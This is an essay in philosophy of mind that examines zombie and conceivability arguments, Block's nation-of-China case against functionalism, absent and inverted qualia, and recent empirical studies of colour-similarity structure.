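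Chalmers thinks Hill and McLaughlin have explained too little. We also use different faculties to think about colour and shape, which explains why we can conceive of red squares but doesn't suggest that red squares are impossible. To explain a strong necessity, they would have to show why we can conceive of a thing even though it is impossible, as Kripke did for heat. Loar's comparison comes closer to doing so. But the walker and the botanist can think of one plant without realising it because the walker picks it out by how it looks, which is only one of its properties. Loar denies that we pick out tastes by some further property, so, Chalmers argues, Loar can't use the usual explanation of how two different concepts can refer to one thing.

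### Chalmers's dilemma and the replies

In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) offers an argument meant to refute every version of the strategy. Each version relies on some special feature of human beings, such as having concepts that contain the experiences they refer to. Chalmers asks whether we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves who lack this feature.

If we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves who lack our concepts of experience, then the physical facts don't explain why we have those concepts, for the same reason that they don't explain why we have experience. The physicalist has then replaced an explanatory gap between brains and experiences with one between brains and concepts of experience.

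If we can't, then zombies must have the feature too. But Chalmers thinks zombies are not in our epistemic situation, meaning that their beliefs are not true and justified where ours are. Maria correctly believes that she is conscious, while her zombie twin's corresponding belief seems to be false. In a zombie world, one philosopher might say that nobody is conscious, except in the sense of having states that work in a certain way, and another might insist that they are all conscious in a further sense. The second philosopher would be right in our world, but the first seems to be right in theirs. So a feature that Maria shares with her twin can't explain why she has knowledge that her twin lacks.

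In *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet deny that zombies are worse off in this respect, and compare them to people on Twin Earth. When someone there says "water is refreshing", "water" refers to XYZ, and what they say is true. Similarly, they argue, when Maria's zombie twin says "I am conscious", "conscious" refers to states of the twin that play the part experiences play in Maria's life. The twin has such states, so it too says something true. Maria and her twin know equally much, but about different things. Zombies are still to be pitied, because the states they know about don't feel like anything.

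Chalmers replies that when people conceive of a zombie, they conceive of a being that has neither experience nor anything else just as rich to know about. Perhaps we can also conceive of a being that has something just as rich in place of experience, but his argument requires only that we can conceive of the first kind.

Carruthers and Veillet also give an argument that doesn't depend on how we interpret the twin's words. Chalmers's zombie twin has concepts that are isolated from its physical concepts, just as his are. It can therefore conceive of a "zombie-zombie" that matches it physically but lacks "this" state. The isolation of its concepts explains why it finds the zombie-zombie conceivable, since it has no experiences that could explain this. Chalmers thinks and argues in the same way, so the isolation of his concepts should also be enough to explain why he finds zombies conceivable.

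This is a good explanation of why people believe that experience is more than physical, and it resembles the illusionists' argument. But a posteriori physicalists agree with Chalmers that Maria really knows something about her experience that she couldn't infer from physics. They need to explain that knowledge, and it isn't obvious that they can do so with an account of her belief that would be just as good if she had no experience.

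Balog accepts the first half of the dilemma. On her view, if we describe C in physical terms, it follows from P, so we can't conceive of duplicates who lack it. If we describe C in phenomenal terms, as having concepts that contain experiences, it doesn't follow from P, so there is a gap. But a physicalist will say that these are two descriptions of one fact, and that the new gap has the same origin as the old one, since we are again using phenomenal concepts on one side of it.

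Chalmers objects that such a reply is circular, because it already assumes that a gap in explanation need not be a gap in nature. Balog answers that Chalmers assumes the opposite, and that neither side can refute the other without relying on its own starting point. She calls this a stalemate, and thinks it is enough to make physicalism reasonable but not to compel a dualist to accept it. Murillo-Lara attacks the other half of the dilemma, arguing that zombies don't share our epistemic situation because they lack a kind of mental state that we have. He concludes that zombies can't serve Chalmers's purpose if sharing our situation requires having all our psychological attributes.

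Balog's modest conclusion seems right. The strategy lets physicalists explain why zombies would seem possible even if everything were physical. It gives no reason to think that the taste and the brain activity are one property, so physicalists need a separate argument for that, such as the causal argument.

### Turning the argument round

Some critics argue that at least one step of the zombie argument must be wrong, though they don't say which. They argue this because the same reasoning would support a conclusion that is false or that contradicts the original one.

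Balog challenged Chalmers's argument against physicalism in *Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem* (1999). A zombie world would contain zombie philosophers, and some of them would argue, in the same words as Chalmers, that physicalism is false. They would be wrong, because everything in their world is physical. If their premises are as good as his, something must be wrong with his argument too.

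Chalmers replies that the zombies' argument has a false premise. His argument assumes that someone is conscious, which is false when a zombie says it. Balog thinks the zombies' word "conscious" refers to certain brain states, which they do have. To support this she imagines "Yogis", people who can directly recognise some of their own brain states even though those states have no feel. Chalmers objects that a Yogi who entered such a state for the first time would learn only that this sort of state was this sort of state, whereas someone who tastes coffee for the first time learns something substantial. The dispute is again about what a zombie's words mean, which determines whether its argument has a false premise.

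Keith Frankish presents a different parallel in *The anti-zombie argument* (2007). An anti-zombie is a conscious duplicate of one of us that has only our microphysical properties and whatever these bring with them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, anti-zombies seem conceivable, so if whatever is conceivable is possible, they are possible. But if purely physical facts make an anti-zombie conscious, the same facts would make a zombie conscious, and it would not be a zombie. Zombies and anti-zombies can't both be possible, so either one of them is not really conceivable or some conceivable things are impossible.

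Marton and Sturgeon had already given a version that uses the logic of possibility. It seems conceivable that P necessitates Q, since physicalism isn't obviously contradictory. By Chalmers's principle, it is therefore possible that P necessitates Q. In the standard logic of metaphysical possibility, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, so P does necessitate Q and physicalists are right about experience. But it also seems conceivable that P does not necessitate Q, and the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that P does not necessitate Q.

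Campbell, Copeland and Deng generalise the point in *The Inconceivable Popularity of Conceivability Arguments*. They claim that every argument of this type has a "mirror argument", which is valid, has the opposite conclusion, and rests on premises modelled on those of the original. They apply this to the zombie argument, Descartes's argument for dualism, Kripke's argument about pain, and arguments that God must exist because a necessary God is conceivable. Anyone who uses such an argument has to find a fault in its mirror argument, but Campbell, Copeland and Deng think that the reasoning for the original premises supports the mirrored ones equally well.

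Chalmers replies that physicalism about experience is not conceivable in the sense that matters. We may be unable to rule it out at first glance, but many people find it very hard to imagine how an experience could be a physical process. He doesn't think this difficulty is obvious enough to serve as a premise against physicalism, but he also denies that his opponents can assume that physicalism is conceivable in this sense. If, as he believes, reasoning alone can establish that whatever is conceivable is primarily possible, then it can also show that P does not necessitate Q. Sepetyi (2019) defends this reply in *Why Phenomenal Zombies Are Conceivable Whereas Anti-Zombies Are not*.

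Chalmers also says that conceiving of a zombie world requires supposing only what that world contains, whereas conceiving that P necessitates Q requires supposing something about all possible worlds. He says he could reasonably restrict his principle to the first kind of supposition, though he prefers not to. This restriction would block the version by Marton and Sturgeon, but perhaps not Frankish's, because we can describe an anti-zombie without mentioning other worlds. We suppose a world that contains our physics, nothing extra, and conscious people.

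A dualist will answer that anyone who imagines this has imagined the tastes as well as the physics. But that assumes tastes are something extra, which is the question at issue. The mirror arguments make it hard for Chalmers to persuade people who find zombies and anti-zombies equally conceivable, because such people have no more reason to accept his first premise than Frankish's. The arguments don't show that Chalmers is wrong, since he can consistently say that zombies are conceivable and anti-zombies are not.

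David Braddon-Mitchell uses a similar idea to explain why zombies seem conceivable when, in his view, they are not. If an oracle told us that our world was purely physical, we would conclude that pain was physical, not that nobody had ever felt it. So perhaps "pain" has a conditional meaning, and refers to a non-physical property if there is one of the right sort and to a physical property otherwise. Since we don't know that dualism is false, we can conceive that zombies are possible, and we confuse this with conceiving of zombies. Chalmers agrees about how we would react to the oracle but explains it differently. He says we are more certain that we feel pain than of any theory about it, and we know that we feel it from experience, not from the meaning of the word.

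### Duplicates in structure and duplicates in full

If all these replies to the physicalist succeed, the argument leaves a choice between dualism and Russellian monism. Russellian monists trace experience to an aspect of matter's nature that physics doesn't describe, but they disagree about what that aspect is. Panpsychists think it consists of very simple experiences, while panprotopsychists think it consists of properties that aren't themselves experiences but make up experiences when combined in the right way.

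Russellian monists distinguish two kinds of physical duplicate. A structural duplicate of Maria has parts that match hers in number, arrangement and behaviour, but it has schmass and other substitutes in place of mass and charge. It would behave as Maria does, but it might have no experience at all, because its matter could have a different hidden nature. A full duplicate has matter with the same hidden nature as hers, so it must have the same experiences. Russellian monists can therefore agree with Chalmers that zombies are possible if a zombie is only a structural duplicate, and with physicalists that zombies are impossible if a zombie is a full duplicate. Chalmers regards Stoljar's suggestion about unknown physical facts as a version of Russellian monism.

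Mass is a physical property if anything is, so a Russellian monist who wants to count as a physicalist can say that the hidden nature of mass is simply what mass is. Chalmers allows this, but he thinks the resulting view has much in common with property dualism and that many physicalists will not want it. Balog would exclude it, because she takes physicalism to require that the basic ingredients of the world have neither experience nor anything that stands in for it at the smallest scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Russellian monists also seem unable to explain why one hidden nature should give rise to experience when another that plays the same physical role does not. If they have to accept this as a brute fact, they have not given the kind of explanation that physicalists hoped for.

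Philip Goff thinks opponents of physicalism can avoid this ambiguity by using ghosts instead of zombies. A ghost, in his sense, is a subject of experience with no physical nature. He argues that ghosts are conceivable and therefore possible, and that physicalists can't answer this argument by appealing to the hidden nature of matter, because a ghost has no matter. Physicalists are likely to question whether ghosts are conceivable, as they do with zombies.

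Russellian monism also has to explain how the hidden natures of billions of particles add up to one person tasting coffee, which philosophers call the combination problem. Panpsychists must explain how many tiny subjects could make up a larger one, while panprotopsychists must explain how things that are not experiences could make up an experience. Jeff Speaks notes in his lecture handout *Russellian monism* that this problem casts doubt on whether the view avoids the conceivability argument. If we can conceive of all Maria's particles having their hidden natures while nobody tastes the coffee, then Chalmers's reasoning threatens Russellian monism as well.

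## Functional duplicates without experience

The zombie argument is about copies that match Maria atom for atom. Functionalists have to defend a stronger claim, that anything organised as she is has her experiences, whatever it is made of. If a functional duplicate of Maria could be in the state that functionalists identify with tasting bitterness and yet taste nothing, then tasting bitterness is not that state. The duplicate doesn't have to exist, or even be possible under our laws of nature, because a true identity holds in every possible world.

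Physicalism is compatible with such a case, because a duplicate made of other materials differs from Maria physically as well as in experience. *On Leaving Out What It's Like* recounts that functionalism was attacked with the kind of argument Descartes had used against materialism. Block, who made the best-known attack, was not a dualist. He thought it reasonable to suppose, tentatively, that qualia depend on the physiology or chemistry of the brain's information processing.

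### A billion people for an hour

Block begins with a body that looks like a human being's, say Maria's, but has a hollow head. Nerves from the sense organs control a bank of lights inside the head, and a set of buttons works the nerves that move the muscles. A crowd of little men in the cavity carries out a machine table that describes Maria, which works like the Coke machine's but is vastly larger. Each man's only job is to handle one entry, which takes very little intelligence. A card on the wall shows the system's current state. If the card reads G and light 17 comes on, the man responsible for that combination presses button 191 and changes the card to M.

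In the famous version, the government of China agrees to realize a human mind for an hour, with the country's billion citizens replacing the little men. Each citizen has a two-way radio linked to other citizens and to the artificial body, and satellites visible from anywhere in the country display the letter for the current state. When the body sips coffee, its tongue sends a signal. The citizen whose entry matches both that signal and the displayed letter radios back the response, perhaps one that starts the mouth saying "bitter". The letter then changes, and another citizen's entry applies. Only one entry applies at a time, so almost everyone is idle at any moment. In Block's version each citizen carries out one entry, though people often retell the story with each citizen playing a neuron.

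Block argues that the system can share Maria's organisation even if it runs for only an hour. Her organisation includes how she would react to a week of reading nothing but the *Reader's Digest*, but Block answers that a table's unused entries count too, and that all of them are true of the system for that hour. Only signals in the artificial body's own nerves count as inputs, so a flood on the Yangtze that wrecked the system without troubling Maria would not be an input, just as a bomb that wrecked a computer would not be an input to the computer.

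We can state the argument like this:

1. If functionalism is true of experience, anything in the functional state that Maria is in when she tastes bitterness also tastes bitterness.
2. The people of China and the artificial body could together be in that state.
3. There would be nothing it is like to be that whole system.
4. So functionalism is not true of experience.

Each citizen is conscious, of course. The argument concerns a further subject that the citizens would make up between them.

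Block's argument depends mostly on the claim that the system would feel nothing, and he knows that this claim starts as an intuition. He says only that there is "prima facie doubt" about the system's experience, which gives us a corresponding doubt about functionalism. To go further, he relies on the principle that we shouldn't accept a theory with an absurd consequence if we have no independent reason to believe the consequence, no way to explain the absurdity away and no good reason to believe the theory. He thinks common-sense functionalism fails on every count. The body's winces and screams don't show that the system feels pain, because we can explain them by the fact that its makers set out to imitate someone who winces and screams.

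### Aliens in the atoms

Perhaps the system seems mindless because it contains so many other minds. Putnam had already tried to exclude such cases when he proposed that pain is a functional state. He stipulated that nothing can feel pain if it divides into parts that could each feel pain separately, so that a swarm of bees wouldn't count as a single thing that feels pain.

Block answers with a story about a distant part of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible and some intelligent creatures are smaller than our elementary particles. To imitate our kind of matter, they build spaceships the size of electrons and protons and fly them so that large masses of ships behave exactly like carbon, oxygen and other elements. You found a colony there without noticing anything odd. You eat the local food and breathe the local air, and within a few years your body consists mostly of these ships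 and their crews. Block thinks you would feel pain just as before, since your synapses still work the same way. Putnam's rule implies that you would have lost the capacity for pain and that nobody, including you, could notice.

So a system isn't mindless just because some of its parts have minds. Block says the case is about as convincing if, instead of you changing gradually, your spouse has consisted of the ships since birth. He also thinks it would make little difference if the crews were deliberately trying to reproduce your organisation. He suggests the important point is that the ships leave your psychology and neurophysiology as they were. The nation of China has neither, so we may be reluctant to credit it with experience partly because we reasonably believe that experience depends on one or the other.

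That diagnosis poses a problem for both sides. It gives Block's intuition a rational basis, but it also suggests that a functional duplicate still has experience if it matches the original in fine enough detail.

### How closely the nation matches a person

A functionalist can therefore say that the nation feels nothing because it doesn't copy Maria closely enough. The machine table gives Maria one overall state at a time and specifies which comes next. It doesn't describe how she stores a memory of yesterday's coffee or compares that coffee with today's. Psychofunctionalists can require a duplicate to match these processes too, and so deny experience to the nation without giving up their theory.

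Block responds by changing the little men's jobs so that they carry out whatever basic operations psychologists find in Maria. One might produce items from a list, for example, while another checks whether they match something in memory. Every psychological theory true of her is then true of the system. Block concedes that this is a strong reason to credit it with her beliefs and memories, which psychologists can hope to explain, but he still doubts that it has her experiences. Psychologists can measure how reports of loudness vary with the amplitude of a sound, but they would get the same measurements from a system with no experience if it matched her psychologically. Block concludes that qualia may lie outside psychology.

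This reply assumes that a psychological duplicate without experience is possible, which psychofunctionalists deny. It will persuade people who already think that the new system, like the old one, lacks experience. Block seems less confident as the match becomes finer. In a note, he considers a billion little men who each simulate one neuron, and says that here intuition "seems to founder". A functionalist who requires a match at the level of neurons can reasonably take this as a concession. The original story refutes, at most, theories that require only a much coarser match.

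### Whether the intuition is worth anything

The nation would also be enormous, and so slow that nobody could hold a normal conversation with the artificial body, because people with radios can't keep up with neurons. Block replies that speed shouldn't matter. We might meet creatures that seem almost inanimate until we watch them on time-lapse film and see them chatting, perhaps about how they can understand us only in slow motion. He uses this example to defend the claim that the nation matches Maria, but a functionalist can also use it to argue that, since slow creatures can seem lifeless when they aren't, the nation's slowness may be part of why it seems so unlikely to feel anything.

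Size can mislead us in the same way. In 1714 Leibniz imagined a thinking machine as large as a mill. A visitor who walked inside would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. A visitor small enough to walk around Maria's brain wouldn't find an explanation there either. We picture the nation from the inside, one radio operator at a time, so it isn't surprising that we don't find an experience such as the taste of coffee there.

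Dennett makes a related complaint about John Searle's thought experiment in which someone follows rules for producing replies in a language they don't understand. He thinks it works by getting people to imagine "too simple a case", when a system that could hold the conversation would need billions of coordinated actions. The complaint also applies to the China example, where most of us picture a few people with radios and leave the rest vague. Dennett says he wasn't offering his own description of the conversational system as proof that it would understand anything, and the complaint likewise gives no reason to think that the nation has experiences.

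William Lycan goes further in *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009), arguing that every difficulty about experience in machines, including the puzzles about zombies and absent qualia, is equally a difficulty about experience in human beings. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers makes a similar point about the thought experiment in which the people of China simulate a brain. If we didn't already know that a hundred billion neurons give rise to experience, he argues, we would find it as hard to believe as the idea that a billion people with radios could.

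Block anticipates this objection and agrees that no physical mechanism looks like a plausible seat of qualia, "least of all a brain". But he argues that we know we have both brains and experiences, which gives us an overwhelming reason to set aside doubts about brains, and that we have no such reason in the case of the nation. He also imagines X-rays showing that his own head is full of trained fleas, each carrying out one entry of his machine table. If he knows for certain that he has experiences, then at least one system of this kind has them. Block says this is no objection to him because it assumes what he doubts, that such a system has experiences, like asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God.

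Block is right that the two cases differ in what we know, but that doesn't make the intuition about China any more reliable. Someone who had never heard of neurons and relied on the same intuition would have wrongly concluded that brains can't have experiences. So we don't know whether the nation would feel anything. This may be enough for Block's modest claim that functionalists need to give an argument, but it is much less than a counterexample. Chalmers describes the debate as a stand-off between intuitions, and tries to break it by imagining the gradual replacement of a brain's neurons.

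His reply also uses "could" in a different sense, because he is asking whether the nation would have experiences under our laws of nature. He thinks an appropriately organised population might. He grants that a nation without experience is at least intelligible, and that, given certain assumptions about possibility, this would refute the view that experiences are functional states. Physicalists resist those assumptions in the case of zombies, and a functionalist can resist them here by saying that the nation's lack of experience is conceivable but impossible.

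### Accepting that a nation could be conscious

A functionalist can also accept that the nation would taste the coffee, desperate as that sounds. Schwitzgebel (2015) argues in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* that materialists are already close to saying something similar about a real country. They generally agree that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious even if their bodies were very different. He thinks accepting both claims makes it hard to deny that groups can be conscious.

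Schwitzgebel's best case is a species from a planet around the star Antares. The Antareans look like woolly mammoths. They visit Earth, learn our languages, hold political office and love Shakespeare, though they take about ten times as long as we do to think. Their heads and humps turn out to contain no neurons, only ten million insects whose interactions produce everything the Antareans do. No single insect understands Shakespeare. If we would have called the Antareans conscious before finding the insects, Schwitzgebel sees no good reason for a materialist to stop doing so afterwards. One of Block's arguments also doesn't apply to them, because they evolved from ant colonies and so we can't dismiss their winces as the work of someone imitating us.

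Schwitzgebel claims only that the United States has the features materialists usually think make brains special. It is not a functional duplicate of anybody, but it pursues goals, responds to threats, monitors itself through bodies such as the Census Bureau and issues statements about its own attitudes. Its people also exchange a great deal of information. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with some 10^3 connections each, or 10^14 in total. The country has about 3 × 10^8 people, each with roughly 10^8 light-sensitive cells in an eye. If one part in 300 of what those cells receive counts as information from other people, the total is also 10^14.

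Putnam's rule against minds made of minds would exclude the country, but it also has the consequence for the colonist described above. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has a more principled version of the rule. He holds that consciousness is integrated information and that, when one integrated system contains another, only the one that integrates the most information is conscious. Schwitzgebel points out that a large enough election, with enough questions on the ballot, might then make the country more integrated than its voters. One more postal vote could end every voter's experience without changing how any of them behaves.

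Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the idea, that the abilities of the United States may come mostly from those of individual people and too little from how they interact for the country to be conscious. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit spots a snake largely through one part of its visual system, which passes the result to the rest of the animal. In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), Kammerer offers materialists another way to avoid concluding that the country is conscious. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel objects that Kammerer's principle is ad hoc, may not exclude actual groups, and implausibly makes a group's experience depend on structural details inside its members.

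The argument is much stronger about the Antareans than about the United States. The estimate of 10^14 measures how much information passes between people, but is little evidence of whether it is organised in the way experience requires. Schwitzgebel partly agrees, and isn't sure whether he has given a reason to believe in a conscious country, a challenge to materialists to say what it lacks, or a reason to distrust grand theories of mind. Functionalists need only the Antareans, because if a crowd of insects can enjoy Shakespeare, it is no longer absurd that a group of citizens could together taste coffee.

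### Whether missing experience would be detectable

These replies all try to weaken the intuition about China. In *Functionalism and Qualia* (1975), Shoemaker tried to show that the intuition has to be false. He was answering a 1972 paper in which Block and Fodor suggested that two people might be in the same functional state when only one of them felt anything.

Shoemaker starts from the fact that pain makes people wince and also makes them believe that they are in a state that feels a certain way. Causing this belief is part of pain's functional role, so if Maria's functional duplicate burned its tongue, it would wince as she does and believe that it felt something awful. Neither its behaviour nor its own introspection could reveal that it felt nothing. We might find a physical difference between its brain and ours, but before we could conclude from this that it felt nothing, we would need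 reasons to think that the difference mattered and that our own pains were genuine. Shoemaker argues that if behaviour and introspection are good enough evidence in our case, they are good enough in the duplicate's. If they aren't, nobody knows whether anyone has ever felt anything, which he thinks is absurd because people plainly do know how they feel.

One objection to Shoemaker's argument is that a functionalist can't define pain partly by the beliefs it causes unless those beliefs have functional definitions too. Shoemaker concedes that a belief about a particular feel may not have a functional definition, because he allows that functional duplicates might see colours differently. But he needs only the belief that one is in some state or other with a feel, which isn't about any particular feel.

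Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, sets the argument out in steps:

1. If absent qualia are possible, the way pain feels makes no difference to what pain causes.
2. If a feature of a mental state makes no difference to what the state causes, we can't know about it.
3. We do know how pain feels.
4. So absent qualia are not possible.

Block rejects the argument's first step, though he accepts that we know how pain feels and doesn't dispute that we know only what affects us. Even if some system has "ersatz pain", a state with all the causes and effects of pain but no feel, it doesn't follow that the feel of Maria's pain has no effects. An electrical computer could have exactly the same functional organisation as a hydraulic one, which works by pumping fluid through pipes, but that wouldn't show that the fluid makes no difference to the hydraulic computer. Similarly, some mousetraps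 work without springs, but an ordinary mousetrap still works because of its spring. The awful feeling may be what makes Maria wince and complain, while something else causes the same behaviour in her duplicate.

Block thinks Shoemaker confuses two claims in his argument. The first is that Maria's pain could lose its feel and still have the same effects. That would mean the feel has no causal role, like the colour of the wires inside a sealed computer, but believers in absent qualia don't have to accept this claim. The second is that a different state, in a different system, could have the same effects without the feel. Believers in absent qualia do accept this, but it doesn't imply that the feel has no causal role in Maria. Anyone who already thinks pain is a functional state can easily confuse the two claims, because on that view any state with all the same causes and effects is pain.

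Shoemaker held to his conclusion in his 1981 reply, *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*. He stresses that functionalism fails as a general philosophy of mind if a state without any feel ("ersatz pain") could be functionally equivalent to pain. Defenders of his view can still challenge Block by asking about knowledge instead of effects. Even if the feel of Maria's pain causes her belief that she is in pain, ersatz pain would have caused the same belief, so she can't tell by introspection which of the two she has.

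Block could answer that we often know things without being able to rule out every perfect imitation. Maria knows that there is a lemon on her table, although a good enough wax copy would have fooled her. But she could cut the lemon open. If she doubted whether her pain was real, she would have no further test, because every belief she could form about it would be the same either way. Chalmers thinks that we are directly acquainted with our pains, and on that view Maria has no need to tell hers apart from an imitation. If introspection is instead just one more way for a state to cause a belief, it is much harder to say what she knows that her duplicate doesn't.

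Even if Block's reply succeeds, it doesn't show that ersatz pain is possible, and he says he doesn't expect his examples to convince anyone that it is. The case for its possibility still rests on systems like the nation of China. If Shoemaker's argument works, the nation would feel something, provided that its states play the roles of pain and of beliefs about pain. Some functionalists may want to accept this argument and still say that the nation is too crude a copy to feel anything. They have to explain why the nation doesn't even believe it is in pain, although it insists that it is and its internal states lead it to say so in much the same way as Maria's do.

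## Functional duplicates with different experiences

In 1689 John Locke wondered whether a violet might look to one man the way a marigold looks to another. Both men would call violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow" and sort flowers by colour equally well, so Locke thought nobody could ever find out. He believed that people's sensations were mostly alike and said there might be many reasons to think so, but he gave none. The French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche had written fifteen years earlier that few people have exactly the same sensations of red, yellow and blue.

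Block and Fodor used Locke's idea against functionalism in 1972. Suppose Maria has a functional duplicate. Ripe tomatoes look to the duplicate the way grass looks to Maria, and vice versa, although both call tomatoes "red". If such a duplicate is possible, Maria's experience of seeing a tomato is not a functional state, because her duplicate is in the same functional state but has a different experience.

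This argument would establish less than the argument from absent qualia. The duplicate is conscious, so a functionalist could concede the case and still hold that the right organisation guarantees some experience. But the argument is harder to dismiss, because the duplicate can be a human being with an ordinary brain, so nobody has to judge whether a nation of people communicating by radio feels anything. The duplicate is also correct when it believes that it is having an experience.

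Block and Fodor supported the possibility of a functional duplicate with swapped colour experiences by saying that the idea is coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* objects that if coherence were enough, a functional duplicate with no experience would refute functionalism more simply. Swapped colours add to the case against functionalism only if they are less far-fetched than a lack of experience, ideally because they could occur in creatures with our biology. Whether such creatures could have swapped colours depends on how our colour experiences are related to one another.

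### What an undetectable swap requires

A quality space is a map of experiences on which experiences that people judge to be more similar are closer together. Orange is near red and far from blue. Researchers have mapped colours in detail but know much less about tastes. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) points out, for example, that we can't easily predict whether most people would find a dry red wine more like a sweet red or a dry white.

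Write d(x, y) for the distance between experiences x and y, and suppose that wherever Maria has experience x, her duplicate has experience f(x). When they compare the same two objects, Maria judges a difference of d(x, y) and her duplicate a difference of d(f(x), f(y)). They will agree about every pair only if

d(f(x), f(y)) = d(x, y) for all x and y.

The mapping must also use every experience in the space exactly once. Such a mapping is called a symmetry, like the reflection of a square onto itself. If the space's only symmetry leaves every experience where it is, then any rearrangement of Maria's experiences will make at least one of her duplicate's judgments differ from hers.

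An evenly spaced colour circle has symmetries. Suppose red is at 0°, orange at 45°, yellow at 90°, lime at 135°, green at 180°, turquoise at 225°, blue at 270° and purple at 315°. Reflecting the circle so that a colour at angle θ goes to 180° − θ swaps red with green, orange with lime, and purple with turquoise, and leaves yellow and blue where they are. Orange and purple are 90° apart. Where Maria sees them, her duplicate sees lime and turquoise, which are also 90° apart. The reflection preserves the angle between every pair of colours, because subtracting both angles from 180° doesn't change the gap between them.

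Turning the circle by 45° would preserve the distances too, but tomatoes would look orange to the duplicate. Orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, whereas some reds don't look like a mixture, so the duplicate would describe tomatoes differently. An undetectable swap has to preserve every relation people can notice, not just similarity.

Real colours also differ in lightness, which creates a problem for Locke's example. The philosopher C. L. Hardin has made this kind of objection, which Bernard Harrison first raised in 1967. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue. Suppose, for illustration, that their lightness is 8 and 4 on a ten-point scale. If we show Maria a vivid yellow card and a vivid blue one, she will say the yellow card is lighter. To a duplicate with yellow and blue swapped, the yellow card looks blue with a lightness of 4 and the blue card looks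 yellow with a lightness of 8, so the duplicate will say the blue card is lighter.

Swapping only red and green avoids this problem but creates another. The Munsell system, a standard map of colours, places five evenly spaced hues around a circle in the order red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Red is two steps from blue and green is only one, so swapping red and green while leaving blue alone would change the distances. The psychologist Stephen Palmer suggested swapping yellow with blue and black with white at the same time, which solves the problem of lightness. But dark yellow looks brown, which seems a different colour from yellow, while light and dark blues both look blue.

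Hardin adds that red is by nature a warm colour and green a cool one, so an inverted subject would have to experience a cool red, which is incoherent. Block replies that warmth and coolness could be swapped as well, unless something in the experience itself ties it to behaviour. Dennett thinks such ties exist, since red excites people and blue calms them, but the one source he cites calls the research "relatively second-rate".

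Shoemaker and Block reply more generally that the duplicate needn't have human colour vision. We know roughly what it would be like to see only shades of grey, as in old films, and swapping light and dark might preserve all the relations between them. There could also be people much like us whose colours were more evenly arranged. Functionalism is a theory of what experiences are, so it would be odd to defend it by saying it holds for our colour experiences but not for theirs. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon answer that every possible quality space must be asymmetrical. Without that very strong claim, the asymmetries of human colour don't defeat the argument against functionalism. But they do make it less appealing, because its defenders again have to rely on imaginary creatures.

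### Matching people's colours without labels

Researchers have recently tested how much of our colour experience we can identify from the similarities between colours alone. Most earlier studies assumed that one person's experience of a red patch corresponds to another's. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Is my "red" your "red"?*. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people how different the two colours in a pair looked. The 93 colours made 4,371 pairs, including each colour paired with itself.

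Nobody rated more than 162 pairs, which is too few to map one person's colours, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time and made one map for each group. A program then searched for the matching between two maps that best preserved the distances within them. It had no information about which colour each point stood for. Only afterwards did the researchers check how often it had matched a colour with itself. They did this for 20 random pairs of groups in each comparison, with these average results:

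| Groups compared | Right colour ranked first | Right colour in top three | Right colour in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The maps of people with typical colour vision didn't match those of colour-blind people, even though the distances between colours were fairly similar overall. The correlation was 0.66 in the pair of groups that the researchers describe in detail. The maps probably failed to match because reds and greens lie close together on the colour-blind map.

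I think the successful matches support Hardin. If the colour map had an exact symmetry, the program would have been as likely to match red with its mirror image as with red. It usually found the right colour or a near neighbour, so the map must be fairly asymmetric.

The matches can't show that two people have the same experiences, and Kawakita and colleagues don't claim that they do. They treat shared structure as necessary but not sufficient. If Maria's duplicate had swapped colours that preserved every relation between them, it would give the same ratings as Maria, and their maps would match perfectly. A lopsided map rules out only rearrangements of Maria's own experiences. Her duplicate might still have experiences unlike any of hers that form a map of the same shape. The ratings were also pooled, so they can't be used to compare any two individuals. The researchers estimate that doing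 so would take more than 4,000 judgments from each person.

Language models give us reason to be cautious about inferring similar experiences from matching colour similarities. The same method also matches people's colour similarities with those that these models produce, and *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* includes GPT-4 in its comparisons. Kawakita and colleagues don't conclude that language models have experiences like ours, and the philosopher Keith Allen also points out in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that this wouldn't follow.

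Similarity ratings also may not measure experience specifically. A related study by Moriguchi and colleagues compared children with adults, and Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) presents it as evidence that "color qualia structures" stay much the same across ages. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, object that models of basic colour signals account well for such ratings, which could reflect processing at any level from the eye to the cortex. They also reproduced the small differences between children and adults just by adding random noise to the adults' answers.

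Measuring brain activity doesn't remove the difficulty. Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded activity in the visual areas of 15 people's brains and could predict from it which colour a person was looking at. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* reports Bartels's view that such findings can't show how it feels to see red.

### Swapped pigments in the eye

Some people's colour experiences probably differ slightly. In 1968 Leo Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 people which light looked pure green, neither bluish nor yellowish, and the answers ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. A functionalist can accept these differences, since they show up in what people say. The genetics of colour blindness suggests a case that is more threatening to functionalism.

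*Pseudonormal Vision* (Nida-Rümelin, 1996) starts from a simple model of colour vision. The retina has three types of cone, which normally contain three different pigments. If r, g and b are the levels of activity in the R-, G- and B-cones, one channel to the brain carries r − g and another carries r + g − b. A positive value in the r − g channel goes with a reddish appearance, and a negative value with a greenish one. In people with red-green blindness, the R-cones and G-cones contain the same pigment (the G pigment in some people, the R pigment in others), so r − g is always zero.

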